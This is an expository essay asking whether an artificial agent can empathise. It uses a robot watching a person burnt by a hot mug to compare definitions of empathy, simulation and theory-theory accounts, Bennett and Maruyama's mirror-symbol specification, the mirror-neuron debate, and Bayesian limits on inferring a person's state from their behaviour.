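# Can an Artificial Agent Empathise by Modelling What People Perceive and Feel?

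## What it would mean for a machine to empathise

Empathy is a loose name for several abilities that let one person know what another is going through, share some of it, and care about it. The psychologist Edward Titchener brought the word into English in 1909 to translate the German *Einfühlung* ("feeling into"). The philosopher Theodor Lipps used the German term for the way an onlooker inwardly imitates another person's face or gesture and so grasps the feeling behind it. Before 1909, English writers had mostly said "sympathy" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Empathy*). Artificial empathy is the attempt to give computers and robots human-like versions of these abilities. Zhu and Luo (2023), in *Toward Artificial Empathy for Human-Centered Design*, find the idea in social robotics, education, health care and marketing.

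A small kitchen accident shows how the abilities differ. A person grips a mug of coffee, finds it far too hot, and jerks their hand away in view of a household robot's camera.

The robot might predict that the person will next shake the hand or turn towards the sink. With enough video of people in kitchens, it could do this from the pattern of motion alone, without representing heat or pain. Or it might infer with high probability that the person has a burnt palm, and carry on stacking plates. The robot might also have its own damage signal, which normally rises when its gripper overheats but also rises when it sees the jerk. It could then pull back its gripper while holding no information about the person. Or it might fetch cold water. A robot with a standing goal of limiting injuries in the house could do that on hearing a yelp, before working out whether the hand was burnt, cut or stung.

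The robot may also be able to record whether a rising damage signal concerns the person's hand or its own gripper, but this ability need not show in its behaviour.

The four abilities are telling what a person perceives, sharing it, knowing whose state it is, and being moved to help. Forecasting a movement is not by itself any of them. Similar abilities are also separate in people. *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain* (Singer, 2025) reports no significant correlation between how strongly individuals share others' emotions and how well they infer others' thoughts.

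### States, objectives and predictions

A perceptual state is what a person or agent is sensing at a given moment, from the world (sight, sound) or from the body (pain, hunger). For the person with the mug, it includes the look of the coffee and the pain in their palm.

An objective function is the quantity that designers build or train a system to maximise or minimise. A feeling-like objective is an objective function that plays the role that pain, hunger or pleasure plays in a person. The robot's damage signal would be one if training pushed the robot to keep it low, and if a rise in the signal interrupted other tasks and left the robot more cautious around mugs. Calling an objective feeling-like does not imply that the robot feels anything, and philosophers disagree about whether empathy requires feeling. The researchers Michael Timothy Bennett and Yoshihiro Maruyama make such objectives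 central to their specification of an empathetic agent.

State estimation means inferring a person's hidden perceptual or mental state from behaviour and context. Behaviour prediction means forecasting what the person will do or say, with or without a model of that state. Write *o* for everything the robot has observed so far, *s* for the person's state and *a* for the next action. State estimation yields P(*s* | *o*), the probability of each state given the observations, and behaviour prediction yields P(*a* | *o*). A robot can get the second from the first by summing over the possible states:

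P(*a* | *o*) = Σₛ P(*a* | *s*, *o*) · P(*s* | *o*)

A robot can predict a person's next movement by first estimating what the person perceives and feels, or it can learn to predict the movement directly from recordings. Robots using either method may make identical forecasts, so good forecasting is weak evidence that a machine has estimated anything about the person's state. A robot could also correctly infer that a hot mug is burning someone's hand, yet fail to predict that this person will grit their teeth and set the mug down gently.

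### Which abilities count as empathy

Cognitive empathy is knowing what another person is experiencing, however one comes to know it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on empathy raises the possibility that the label is misleading, because it covers someone who uses a diagnosis of depression and general knowledge of the illness to infer that a patient feels sad. Many people reserve "empathy" for understanding the feeling from the inside. Affective empathy is being in a state that resembles the other's because the other is in it. Emotional contagion is catching another's state without representing it as the other's, as when panic spreads through a crowd. Empathic concern, which other writers call sympathy or compassion, is being moved to improve the other's state. The self-other distinction is the capacity to represent whether a state is one's own or someone else's.

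*The empathic brain* (de Vignemont and Singer, 2006) gives the most useful definition of empathy for classifying machines. It sets four conditions, all of which must hold. The table applies each condition to the robot and matches it with the abilities above.

| Condition | At the hot mug | Ability it demands |
|---|---|---|
| One is in an affective state | The robot's own pain-like signal changes | Sharing |
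| The state is isomorphic to the other person's (it has the same form) | The signal resembles pain, and not pity or curiosity | Sharing |
| Observing or imagining the other's affective state brings it about | The jerked hand raises the signal; an overheated gripper does not | Sharing, by way of some sensitivity to the person's state |
| One knows that the other is the source of one's own state | The robot records that the person's pain caused its signal | Knowing whose state it is |

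Working out what a person perceives plays a smaller part here than one might expect. On De Vignemont and Singer's account, a baby who cries because other babies are crying meets the first three conditions, but may not be aware that the others are the source of its distress. Only the fourth condition requires an estimate of the other's state, and a rough one is enough, since a robot cannot attribute its signal to a person's pain without judging that the person is in pain. None of the conditions includes helping the other person.

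The definition excludes three related states, each by a different condition. Cognitive perspective-taking fails the first, because one can infer from a friend's behaviour that she is anxious without being anxious oneself. Sympathy fails the second, because feeling sorry for a jealous man is not the same as feeling jealous. Contagion, as with the crying baby, fails the fourth. So the robot that calculates a burn and goes on stacking plates does not empathise in this sense, nor does the one that pulls its gripper back without identifying why.

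De Vignemont and Singer leave open how closely the observer's state must match the other person's. It might be enough for both states to be unpleasant, or they might also have to agree in intensity and components. A robot whose feeling-like objective is a single number could meet the looser standard but not the stricter one, because the number can match a burn in being bad, and perhaps in how bad it is, but not in being a scalding sensation in the right palm. An observer is also limited by the states it can have itself. De Vignemont and Singer give the example of a person who has never suffered vertigo and so can hardly share the terror of someone looking over a drop, though such a person can still reason about it. Similarly, a robot with no signal that responds to heat or damage could reason about the burn from the mug but could hardly share it.

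Sharing a state does not reliably lead to help either. De Vignemont and Singer argue that empathy has to turn into sympathy before it motivates helping, and that it can instead become personal distress, which is centred on oneself and prompts withdrawal. A robot could therefore satisfy all four conditions and reduce its signal by turning its camera away from the person. They also deny that helping requires empathy, since someone might free a political prisoner out of hatred for the regime. One benefit they propose for empathy goes only to the observer, who sees somebody burnt by a machine and learns to avoid it without being burnt first. A robot could likewise learn from a person's pain to keep its gripper off hot mugs, without helping the person.

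Other authors define empathy more broadly. The psychologist Martin Hoffman required only that a person's feelings fit the other's situation better than their own, so feeling sad for a child who is playing happily, unaware that she is seriously ill, counts as empathy. Zaki et al. (2016), in *Empathy*, treat the motivation to help as a third key component alongside sharing and understanding. The psychologist Daniel Batson counted eight definitions in current use, according to *An emotion-differentiated perspective on empathy with the emotion specific empathy questionnaire*. That paper groups affective empathy with emotional contagion, which De Vignemont and Singer treat as separate. De Vignemont and Singer object that broad definitions allow no precise claims, because a defender can always reply that it depends on the level of empathy in question.

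Whether a machine empathises therefore depends partly on the definition. The plate-stacking robot has cognitive empathy, which many psychologists would call empathy without qualification. But the choice of definition affects only the label. It doesn't change whether the robot estimated the burn, whether its own signal rose, whether it recorded the source, or whether it set out to help.

### Three accounts of how people understand other minds

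Philosophers and psychologists have proposed several accounts of how people get from another's behaviour to another's mind, and each suggests a different machine.

On the simulation account, people use themselves as the model. A chess player who wants to know her opponent's next move imagines having the opponent's position and goals, decides what she would do, and attributes that decision to the opponent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) says that a simulated state must resemble the state it models and must come from reusing the same type of mechanism that produced the original. The reuse condition excludes a mental picture that someone assembled purely by reasoning about how vision works. Resemblance is needed too, because otherwise my picturing the Golden Gate Bridge could count as a simulation of your seeing a banana. There is some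 evidence for reuse in vision, since patients whose brain damage stops them perceiving the left half of space also fail to imagine the left half of a scene. To apply this account to a robot, an engineer would first give it a pain-like signal computed from its own sensors, then run the same circuit on the readings it would get if its gripper were where the person's hand is. This method assumes that robot and person are alike, so if the gripper tolerates 200 degrees, the circuit will produce no pain signal at temperatures that would burn the hand. The engineer also has to decide what the signal should affect. Simulation theorists usually describe simulated states as running "off-line", cut off from their normal effects on behaviour. An off-line pain signal would give the robot an estimate of the burn, but it is doubtful whether the robot would be sharing anything. Letting the signal into the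 robot's real objective makes a better case for sharing but brings the risk of personal distress.

The main rival, which philosophers call theory-theory, holds that people infer hidden states from general principles, much as scientists infer electrons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) describes a network of everyday laws that link mental states to one another and to action, and that are used mainly for prediction and explanation. In the mug example, an observer might reason that fresh coffee is hot, heat damages skin, damaged skin hurts, and people pull away from what hurts them. The corresponding machine has an explicit model with hidden variables for temperature and pain, and it fits those variables to what the camera records. One existing technique is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function that would explain an agent's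 behaviour. Zhu and Luo cite it as a way to model the inference of goals. They also suggest that large language models resemble theory-theory because they draw on a vast store of general human knowledge, though this is an analogy, not a finding about how the models work. A theory-theory machine needs no feeling-like objective, and it can cope with people unlike itself if its principles are right. Some versions of the account, however, weaken the idea that there is a state to estimate. The philosopher Daniel Dennett treats beliefs and desires as something like centres of gravity, which are real enough to calculate with but are nothing beyond the patterns they capture. If the same were true of pain, estimating a person's state would differ much less from predicting their behaviour. But Dennett's proposal fits beliefs and desires better than it fits the pain of a burn, which most people would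 insist is there whether or not anybody finds it useful for prediction.

A third group of philosophers denies that minds are hidden. Krueger, in *Direct Social Perception*, defends the view that people see some mental states directly, because expressive behaviour is part of the state. A friend's slumped shoulders and quiet speech, for example, are part of her sadness. He appeals to people with Moebius syndrome, a facial paralysis present from birth, some of whom describe their emotions as diminished, and to similar reports from people after Botox injections. These cases show that expression affects feeling, but they don't establish that it is part of the emotion, because they fit equally well with the more ordinary idea that the face sends feedback to an emotion located elsewhere. The engineering counterpart is a recogniser that maps faces, posture and voice straight to a label such as "in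 pain", with no separate model of the person's mind. Emotion recognition of this kind is a long-standing branch of computing, and Zhu and Luo treat it as one of the low-level components of artificial empathy. A theory-theorist would answer that the recogniser is also making inferences, only fast ones. Krueger concedes that people cannot see many kinds of mental phenomena, and that emotions have internal parts too. A recogniser might therefore do well on a wince but have little to go on when someone is burned and shows no reaction.

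A designer could combine the three, and the developmental models of artificial empathy that Zhu and Luo review do so to some extent. These models have emotion recognition at the bottom, reasoning about beliefs and desires at the top, and a regulation module that adjusts the machine's raw emotional response to suit its mood, its personality and its relationship with the person. Zhu and Luo connect this module with the self-other distinction, but regulating a response doesn't ensure that the machine can distinguish itself from others. A robot could turn its damage signal down for strangers and up for its owner without recording whose hand was hurt. Zhu and Luo want a tool for understanding people, to help designers discover what users need, rather than an empathic companion. Cognitive empathy alone could be enough for such a tool.

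### What kinds of evidence bear on each ability

The most direct way to check whether a machine can tell what a person perceives is to compare its estimate with the person's own report, and psychologists call the closeness of the match empathic accuracy. Formal analysis can show whether behaviour provides enough information, even in principle, to determine the person's state. Researchers can also search the internals of a trained model for signs that it represents that state rather than only producing a response. To test whether a simulated agent shares the state, an experimenter can read its pain-like signal directly, or switch the signal off and see what changes. Experiments on people and clinical cases can test whether sharing a state helps anyone to identify it, but whether a machine's signal counts as an "affective state" is a philosophical question. Testing whether an agent knows whose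 state it is requires situations in which the two states differ, such as when the agent's gripper is cool and the person's hand is burnt. Helping is easiest to interpret when it uses up something the agent needs, such as battery charge for its own tasks, and when the agent could have quietened its own signal more easily by looking away. Studies of users measure whether people feel understood, which can happen even with a machine that has none of the four abilities.

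## Bennett and Maruyama's specification of an empathetic agent

To understand people by simulation, a machine would need responses of its own that are worth consulting and a way to connect them with what it sees people do. Bennett and Maruyama (2021), in *Philosophical Specification of Empathetic Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, describe an agent that is meant to have both. Their larger aim was to design a machine that could learn what most of the people around it consider ethical. Such a machine needs empathy because people follow many unwritten rules, and it has to work out what people feel and intend before it can follow those rules too. A peer-reviewed version, Bennett and Maruyama (2022), appeared under the same title in *IEEE Transactions on Cognitive and Developmental Systems*. Bennett and Maruyama built no system and ran no experiment, and they make no claim about consciousness.

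### From sensor readings to symbols

A computer can store and rearrange the word "horse" without any notion of what a horse looks like or how it behaves. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. Bennett and Maruyama's answer starts from the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou's proposal that the basic symbols of thought represent states of sensors and actuators (the parts that move a body). In a computer, such a perceptual symbol can be as simple as a bit at a fixed place in memory that a sensor switches on or off. All the bits that coincide at one moment form the agent's perceptual state. The agent extracts and stores small parts of these states, so one memory can correspond to many different moments. The kitchen robot might have one bit for its pain-like signal, one for a command to pull back its gripper, and many for its camera.

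Bennett and Maruyama base their treatment of words and other abstract symbols on the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who divided a symbol into three parts. The spoken word "horse" is the sign, the animal is the referent, and the interpretant is the effect of the sign on whoever hears it. In their scheme, this effect is a set of stored perceptual symbols for the sight, smell and emotion of past encounters with horses. The sight of a horse can also bring the word to mind. The agent's language includes facial expressions and cultural cues as well as words, so a wince could be the sign of a burn, and its interpretant would be whatever the robot had stored from the times its own gripper overheated.

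### Lists, concepts and the weakest sentence

An agent might hold its knowledge of how to respond to the world in one of two ways. It could have a list, *D*, of every acceptable pair of situation and response, or it could have a sentence, *c*, that is true of exactly the pairs in *D*. Bennett and Maruyama call *D* a category and *c* a concept, and they call an agent that has only the list a mimic.

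A mimic might have one entry for a person who burns a hand on a mug and another for a person who burns a hand on a kettle, both with the response "fetch cold water". It has no entry for somebody who touches a hot oven tray. An agent with the concept "cool a burnt hand" can reason back to a response that would make that sentence true, so it can respond to the oven tray burn too. It can also tell people why it fetched the water. On this account, if the agent treats the concept as a goal, the concept is its intent.

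Bennett and Maruyama's example of a mimic is GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which could do small sums but failed with larger numbers, as if it had memorised the answers. I don't think the contrast is that clear, because a trained neural network can respond sensibly to situations it never met in training. That makes it more than a list, even though it may contain nothing that anyone could write out as a sentence.

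An agent never sees all of *D*, only some examples, and many sentences fit them. Bennett and Maruyama have it choose the weakest sentence that is necessary and sufficient for the examples. Such a sentence fits every acceptable pair the agent has seen, excludes the other responses open to it in those same situations, and otherwise rules out as little as possible. Suppose that every burn the robot has seen happened indoors. "Cool a burnt hand" and "cool a burnt hand indoors" both fit. The first is weaker because it is true in more circumstances, and a robot that adopts it will also help with burns outdoors.

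Bennett and Maruyama's claim that the rule picks out cause and effect and ignores mere correlation is too strong. If every burn in the examples involved a steaming mug, then "steam" and "burn" fit the examples equally well, and neither is weaker than the other. They do require that the examples be representative enough and the causal relationships observable, but the claim then depends heavily on those conditions.

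### One symbol for both cases

The agent uses the same sentence to interpret a symbol as to produce it. For a symbol that stands for an action or an experience, *c* is therefore true both when the agent undergoes it and when the agent observes somebody else undergoing it. Such a symbol is a mirror symbol. When the robot sees a person recoil from a mug, the symbol becomes active and retrieves the robot's own stored episodes of overheating.

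The robot needs feeling-like objectives for those episodes to matter to it. An agent can learn a concept from examples people give it, or it can start with only an objective function, try things out, and use whatever scores well as its examples. Bennett and Maruyama assume that designers can supply objectives close to human pleasure, pain and hunger. They don't explain how, and they concede that building them "seems a very difficult proposition".

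Bennett and Maruyama base their definition of empathy on Martin Hoffman's broad view. To empathise is to infer what another individual is experiencing and is likely to want as a result, and to relate this to one's own similar experiences so as to feel something of the same want. So the robot remembers overheating, infers that the person wants the pain to stop, and is pushed somewhat towards the same outcome by its own objective. This definition is less demanding than De Vignemont and Singer's, since the robot has to share a want but not necessarily an affective state of the same form.

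Nothing described so far makes the robot fetch water. As I read the specification, the motive to help would have to come from the ethical concept that the agent has learned from people and attached to all its other goals.

Empathy in this sense requires the agent and the person to have similar compulsions and comparable past experiences. Otherwise they would have formed different concepts from their experiences, and the agent would attribute the wrong intent to the person.

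Even when both conditions hold, the result may be emotional contagion rather than empathy. Bennett and Maruyama say this depends on whether the agent can distinguish itself from the other individual. The mirror symbol can't be used to make that distinction, because it is designed to be the same whether the robot acts or watches another act. The robot would have to keep a separate record of what triggered the symbol, either a reading from its gripper or a movement on camera. Bennett and Maruyama state that the agent needs to make the distinction but don't specify a mechanism for it.

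Bennett and Maruyama also offer a fallback for an agent that has no human-like objectives. It could watch how people react, note how much pain or pleasure they show, and link those reactions to symbols, provided the reactions bear on its own objectives. It could then infer something of what a person is experiencing, and the results could help bring its objectives closer to human ones. This reverses the order of the main proposal, because the agent estimates people's states before it acquires something like their feelings. Adjusting the objectives this way also requires a measure of success. If the only measure is whether the agent reacts as people do, the process could produce an agent that imitates pain behaviour well but has a quite different objective.

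### The hot mug as a table of bits

We can work through a very small version of the scheme by hand. The robot has four bits: P is on when its own pain signal is high, G when its own gripper pulls back, H when the camera shows a person's hand pulling back, and S when steam is in view. The robot must learn a symbol for "burn" from five episodes.

| Episode | P | G | H | S | Burn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
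| Robot grips a steaming mug | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Robot grips a cool mug | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Person grips a steaming mug with bare hands | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Person in oven gloves grips a steaming mug | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | No |
| Person pulls a hand back from a wasp | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |

Four bits allow 16 combinations. The sentence "P, or both H and S" sorts all five episodes correctly and is true in 10 of the 16. The sentence "P, or G, or both H and S" also sorts them correctly and is true in 13. No weaker sentence can fit, because the three remaining combinations are the three episodes without a burn. The rule therefore selects the second sentence. It is a mirror symbol, because it is true of both the robot's burn and the person's, but it is not a very good one, because it classifies every withdrawal of the robot's gripper as a burn, whatever the reason.

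In any language that can express every logical combination of bits, the weakest sentence that fits will always accept everything except the known counterexamples. The rule gives sensible results only if something restricts the sentences the agent can form, and the 2021 specification doesn't define such a restriction.

A bigger problem is that somebody who already knew what a burn was had to fill in the last column. The robot can fill in the first two rows from its own pain signal, but P is 0 in all three rows about people because the robot has no sensor in anybody else's hand. If it used P for every row, it would group the scalded person with the oven gloves and the wasp, and the weakest sentence that fits would be "P or G", which a burnt person can never make true.

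The agent senses only its own pain signal. Before it can have a mirror symbol for pain, it must match what it feels with what it observes. Neither the pain signal nor the weakest-sentence rule provides this match, so either the designers must build it in or the agent must learn it from something else.

### How an agent might learn the match

The robot could watch itself. If its camera is pointed at its gripper when a mug overheats the gripper, it sees a limb pull back from a steaming object just as P rises. We can then replace H with a bit for "some limb pulls back", whoever the limb belongs to. The robot's burn and the person's burn share that bit and S. If the robot has also held steaming mugs with an insulated gripper, and has pulled back from cool objects, it can learn from its own signal alone that the two bits together go with pain, and then apply this to people.

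However, when the robot first sees a burnt person, it will observe both bits with P at 0, which looks like a counterexample. To avoid discarding a good rule, the robot must already know that its own signal carries no information about other bodies. So it needs at least a crude distinction between self and other to learn the match, as well as to tell empathy from contagion afterwards. Self-observation also works better for some states than for others. People can see their own hands but need a mirror to see their faces, and hunger has very few visible signs.

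The robot could also learn by being imitated. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes holds that people come to match actions they perform with actions they see by repeatedly doing and seeing the same thing at once. BrainFacts' *What Scientists Learned Amid the Fluctuating Fad in Mirror Neurons Research* gives her examples of synchronised dancing and a parent imitating a child. A person who winced whenever the robot's gripper overheated would show the robot what a wince looks like at the right moment, but would not be in pain. The robot would learn which sight goes with its own signal, and would have to assume that people who wince unprompted are in a similar state. If its companions laughed at the overheating instead, it might learn to match its pain with laughter.

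Bennett and Maruyama themselves describe a route through language, though not as a solution to this problem. On their account, an agent learns words by associating an experience with the signs that others use during it. If people in the kitchen say "that burns!" when the robot grips the mug, and again when a person does, the phrase is a bit that both episodes share. It could even stand in for the last column of the table. This only works if the speakers are right about the robot. They can't see its pain signal, just as it can't feel theirs, so they will probably go by the steam and the recoil. The designers could help by fitting a light that shows the signal.

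All three routes tie the robot's signal to outward evidence. A separate, more formal question is how far such evidence can identify a hidden state, even with unlimited data.

### The comparison with mirror neurons

Bennett and Maruyama compare mirror symbols to mirror neurons, which they say reflect the emotions of the people we observe and are suspected of playing a role in inferring intent. Neuroscientists first found these cells in area F5 of the macaque's frontal cortex. The cells fire both when the monkey grasps something and when it watches an experimenter do so. *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action*, a review of research on infants, notes that researchers have since observed mirror activity directly in neurons of human surgical patients. There is no longer much doubt that such cells exist, but people disagree about whether they contribute to understanding.

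The neuroscientist Gregory Hickok made the best-known case against the theory in *Eight Problems for the Mirror Neuron Theory of Action Understanding* (2009). He argues that no evidence from monkeys tests it directly. If monkeys understand grasping by means of motor cells in F5, then disrupting F5 should impair their perception of grasping as well as their own grasping. Experimenters had shown that disruption impairs the monkeys' own grasping, but nobody had reported the matching loss in perception. Giacomo Rizzolatti, one of the discoverers of mirror neurons, and his colleague Laila Craighero had already argued that such studies were not feasible, because the mirror system occupies both hemispheres and part of the parietal lobe, other mechanisms can also recognise actions, and a lesion large enough to remove the whole system would cause general cognitive damage. Hickok answers that if motor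 systems underlie understanding, damage that impairs those systems should impair understanding to a corresponding degree, wherever else the mirror system extends.

Supporters concluded from two experiments that mirror neurons code what an action means and not how it looks. In one, 15% of mirror neurons responded to the sound of an action, such as the cracking of a peanut shell. In the other, more than half of the cells tested responded when the experimenter reached behind a screen for an object that the monkey knew was there. Hickok points out that neither experiment measured understanding. He offers a simpler explanation, that F5 may just be a motor area in which sights, sounds and objects become associated with movements, so that the sound of a peanut shell primes the movement for cracking one. He finds a third result harder to dismiss and calls it "very intriguing". Some parietal cells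 responded differently to grasping food to eat it and grasping something to put it in a container, even when the movements were very similar. He suggests that the goal may be coded outside the motor system, which then merely prepares for what comes next, for example by opening the mouth.

"Action understanding" has meant several things. Catmur (2014), in *Unconvincing support for role of mirror neurons in "action understanding"*, lists perceiving an action, identifying its goal, and working out the actor's intentions in a particular context. The role of mirror neurons seems to depend on which of these is meant. Hickok (2012), in *Do Mirror Neurons Subserve Action Understanding?*, thought that the evidence had by then ruled out understanding by motor simulation. A later review by Heyes and Catmur, *What Happened to Mirror Neurons?*, concludes that brain areas with mirror neurons contribute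 to low-level processing of other people's actions, such as telling one type of grip from another, but not to high-level interpretation, such as inferring intentions. The review also finds support for Heyes's view that the cells get their mirror properties through general associative learning.

I don't think this last finding rules out understanding. Press, Heyes and Kilner (2010) argue in *Learning to understand others' actions* that cells that acquire their properties by association may still contribute to inferences about what others are doing. I think the same reasoning applies to the robot, because how a symbol came to be active in both cases doesn't determine what the robot can do with it afterwards.

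The specification of mirror symbols doesn't depend on the dispute over mirror neurons, because an engineer could build a shared symbol whether or not monkeys have one. But the neurons are weak evidence that a shared symbol gives knowledge of intent, and Heyes and Catmur's review found no evidence for that step. They support the claim about emotion even less. Hickok reports that in the most detailed early study, the cells did not respond to faces or to gestures with emotional meaning. Heyes's account of where the cells come from fits the mug table rather well, because it implies that primates too have to learn the match between what they do and what they see.

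*Mirror neuron activity is no proof for action understanding* objects that many researchers treated the firing of mirror neurons as the sign of understanding, when a valid experiment has to measure the two separately. Likewise, a designer who finds a symbol inside a robot that is active for the robot's own burns and for other people's has found a mirror symbol, but would need a separate test to find out whether the robot knows anything about another person's burn.

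### What Bennett changed in 2023 and 2025

Bennett later developed the scheme alone, formally defining "weakest" in *On the Computation of Meaning, Language Models and Incomprehensible Horrors* (2023). The agent has a finite vocabulary of facts that can be true or false, and a statement is a set of those facts taken together. The extension of a statement is the set of all possible statements that include it, and the larger the extension, the weaker the statement. Take a vocabulary of three facts that can all hold at once: a hand pulls back, there is steam, someone yelps. They make eight possible statements, counting the empty one. "A hand pulls back" is part of four of them, while "a hand pulls back and someone yelps" is part of only two, so the first statement is weaker.

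This stops the runaway generalisation in the mug table, because statements can join facts only with "and". But the agent can no longer form "P, or both H and S" unless its vocabulary already contains facts that cover both cases, such as "some limb pulls back". The agent must therefore match felt to observed states through its vocabulary rather than its statements. Bennett describes this vocabulary as the organism's own sensorimotor circuitry.

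The 2023 paper also makes feelings and preferences explicit parts of an organism, and gives a procedure for inferring what another organism intends. Suppose the person with the hot mug throws it aside and splashes the robot, which stops stacking plates. Several goals could explain the throw, such as getting rid of something painful or spoiling the plates. The robot keeps the candidate goals that it would itself most prefer, then chooses the weakest of those. Bennett describes the method as asking what would cause the observer to act like the other organism if the two changed places. Because preference comes first and weakness only breaks ties, a robot that would never spoil plates on purpose will not attribute that goal to a person if a goal it prefers also explains the action.

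Bennett later included the two conditions of 2021 in a longer list of what one organism needs to grasp another's meaning. The organisms must be able to affect one another, have similar feelings and experiences, which lead to similar preferences, and be about as rational as natural selection requires. On this basis he concluded that chatbots like ChatGPT mean nothing by what they say, because no feelings drive them. That conclusion follows mostly from his definition of meaning, and he offers few tests. He also warns that a machine whose feelings were slightly wrong would mean what it said but might be partly or wholly incomprehensible to people.

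Bennett (2025), in *How to Build Conscious Machines*, his doctoral thesis, relaxes the assumption that others are like oneself. Learning costs energy, so it is wasteful to approach every individual as a blank. It is cheaper to predict everyone from one's own preferences to begin with, and then adjust. People do seem to work like this, since they tend to think that others believe what they believe. The mirror symbol has become a prior, a starting estimate that evidence can correct. Bennett doesn't write out the probabilities, but with *s* for the person's state and *o* for what the robot has observed, the idea would look something like this:

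P(*s* | *o*) ∝ P(*o* | *s*) · P(*s*)

The robot can use its own preferences to guess P(*s*), how likely a person is to be in a given state before the robot has observed them. It also needs P(*o* | *s*), how likely a person in that state is to show particular outward signs, and this is the matching problem again. The robot can know that people dislike burns as much as it does without knowing what a burnt person looks like.

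A prior based on oneself can also lead an agent to attribute desires or feelings to things that lack them. Bennett uses such a prior to explain why people ascribe desires to the sun, trees and mountains. A robot that assumed other things were like itself might interpret an oven door springing back as a sign of pain.

The thesis develops the self-other distinction further through what Bennett calls orders of self. A first-order self represents what all of an organism's own interventions have in common, and it lets the organism tell what it has caused from what it has merely observed. For example, a fly on someone's shoulder sees the room move both when it moves and when the person does, and it needs to tell these apart to survive. A second-order self is one organism's prediction of how another sees it, such as what Alice thinks Bob thinks Alice intends. Meaningful communication and basic deception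 both require this. A third-order self adds another level of prediction, which helps with more elaborate plots.

The first-order self is the closest thing in Bennett's work to the mechanism missing from the 2021 specification. But it tracks who caused an event, whereas empathy requires knowing who a state belongs to. If a person spills coffee on the robot's gripper, the robot is damaged by an event it didn't cause. If the robot hands someone a scalding mug, it causes pain that the other person feels. Bennett proves that an organism that learns by the weakness rule will acquire a self of any given order if it can represent one and needs one to stay fit. The proof gives a designer no reason to expect a first-order self in a plate-stacking robot that can manage without one, let alone a record of whose pain is whose.

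The thesis also gives a richer account of feelings. They grow out of valence, which is attraction or repulsion, and a feeling such as hunger is a pattern of attractions and repulsions across different parts of the body. Hunger and thirst may be equally intense overall but differ in quality because their patterns differ. A robot with objectives of this sort could in principle match the components of a person's state as well as its intensity. However, Bennett has dropped the earlier caution about consciousness. He now argues that there is something it is like to be an organism from the first-order self onwards, and that conscious access, which lets an organism report its states, begins with the second-order self.

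Bennett acknowledges that he still hasn't built such a machine. In his thesis's experiments, programs learned binary addition and multiplication from examples, and those that preferred weak hypotheses generalised at 110 to 500% of the rate of those that preferred simple ones. This is some evidence for the weakest-sentence rule as a way to learn arithmetic, but arithmetic doesn't involve understanding anyone else.

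## What behaviour can and cannot reveal about a person's perceptual state

Suppose the kitchen robot has learned which outward signs go with its own pain signal and sees a person pull a hand away from a mug. How much the robot should revise its estimate of the person's pain depends on a few probabilities, some of which are hard to learn by watching people, however long the robot watches.

### From forecasting an action to estimating a state

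Behaviour prediction estimates P(action | context), while state estimation works backwards from the action to P(state | action, context). Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(state | action, context) = P(action | state, context) · P(state | context) / P(action | context)

The denominator in Bayes' rule is the forecast, the overall probability of the action. A system that has learned from recordings how often people in kitchens pull their hands back has this number, and a language model trained to predict human choices might too. The numerator requires a list of the states the person might be in, a prior probability for each, and a likelihood, which is the probability that somebody in that state would act this way. Recordings of behaviour aren't labelled with people's states, so they can't supply these probabilities directly.

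Take a list with only two states, burn and startle. Either the coffee scalded the person's palm or a slamming door made them jump. From the context, the robot gives burn a prior of 0.3 and startle a prior of 0.7. Both states make people pull back with probability 0.9, so after the withdrawal:

P(burn | withdrawal) = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.3

The robot knows no more than it did before about which state the person was in, even if it correctly forecast the withdrawal with 90% confidence.

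The person then goes to the sink and runs cold water over the hand. People do this with probability 0.8 after a burn and 0.1 after a startle:

P(burn | withdrawal, cold water) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.24 / 0.31 ≈ 0.77

An action is evidence about a person's state only if it is more likely in some states than in others. A person is eight times as likely to use cold water after a burn as after a startle, but equally likely to pull away after either.

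The robot could base the figure of 0.8 on its own behaviour. If it nearly always cools its own burns, it can assume that other people do the same, without data about anyone else. This is the simulation account in numerical form. The robot's own responses could help it estimate other people's, but they can also mislead it. Suppose it usually leaves its burns uncooled, and so uses 0.2 instead of 0.8. The probability of a burn is then only 0.06 / 0.13, or about 0.46. The robot now judges the person at the sink slightly more likely to have been startled than burnt, because it has projected its own habits onto them.

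Watching more people would show this observer that one of its assumptions was wrong, but not which one. It expects 13% of the people who pull back to run cold water, but 31% do. Changing the prior can't close the gap, because the observer would expect only 20% even if every withdrawal came from a burn, so it has to change a likelihood. It could raise the chance of cold water after a burn from 0.2 to 0.8, or the chance after a startle from 0.1 to about 0.36. Both changes give the 31% seen in the recordings. The estimated probability that the person at the sink is burnt is 77% with the first change and 19% with the second. This is a failure of identifiability, meaning that no amount of this data can determine which account of the hidden state is correct.

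The failure is harmless if the aim is only to forecast what people will do in the same kitchen, but it matters once conditions change. If somebody fixes the door so that it no longer slams, burns cause all the remaining withdrawals. The first revision then predicts that 80% of people will run cold water, while the second predicts 20%.

Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, contrast models that summarise behaviour with structural models, which infer the preferences behind it. Denmark's tax on new cars, for example, has long been among the highest in the world and has varied so little that past behaviour gives hardly any guide to what a lower tax would do. Economists instead estimated car owners' preferences and used them to simulate other tax rates. A model that only summarises behaviour can forecast the effects of some changes if similar changes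 have happened before. But it can't measure how much better or worse off a change would leave people, and much of what an empathetic agent needs to know is how bad things are for the person.

An uncertain estimate of someone's mind also makes forecasts of their behaviour uncertain. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) deals with agents whose picture of the world an observer can only partly identify from what they do, so it looks for the set of actions an agent might take in new conditions instead of a single forecast.

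### What a person's path suggests about what they saw

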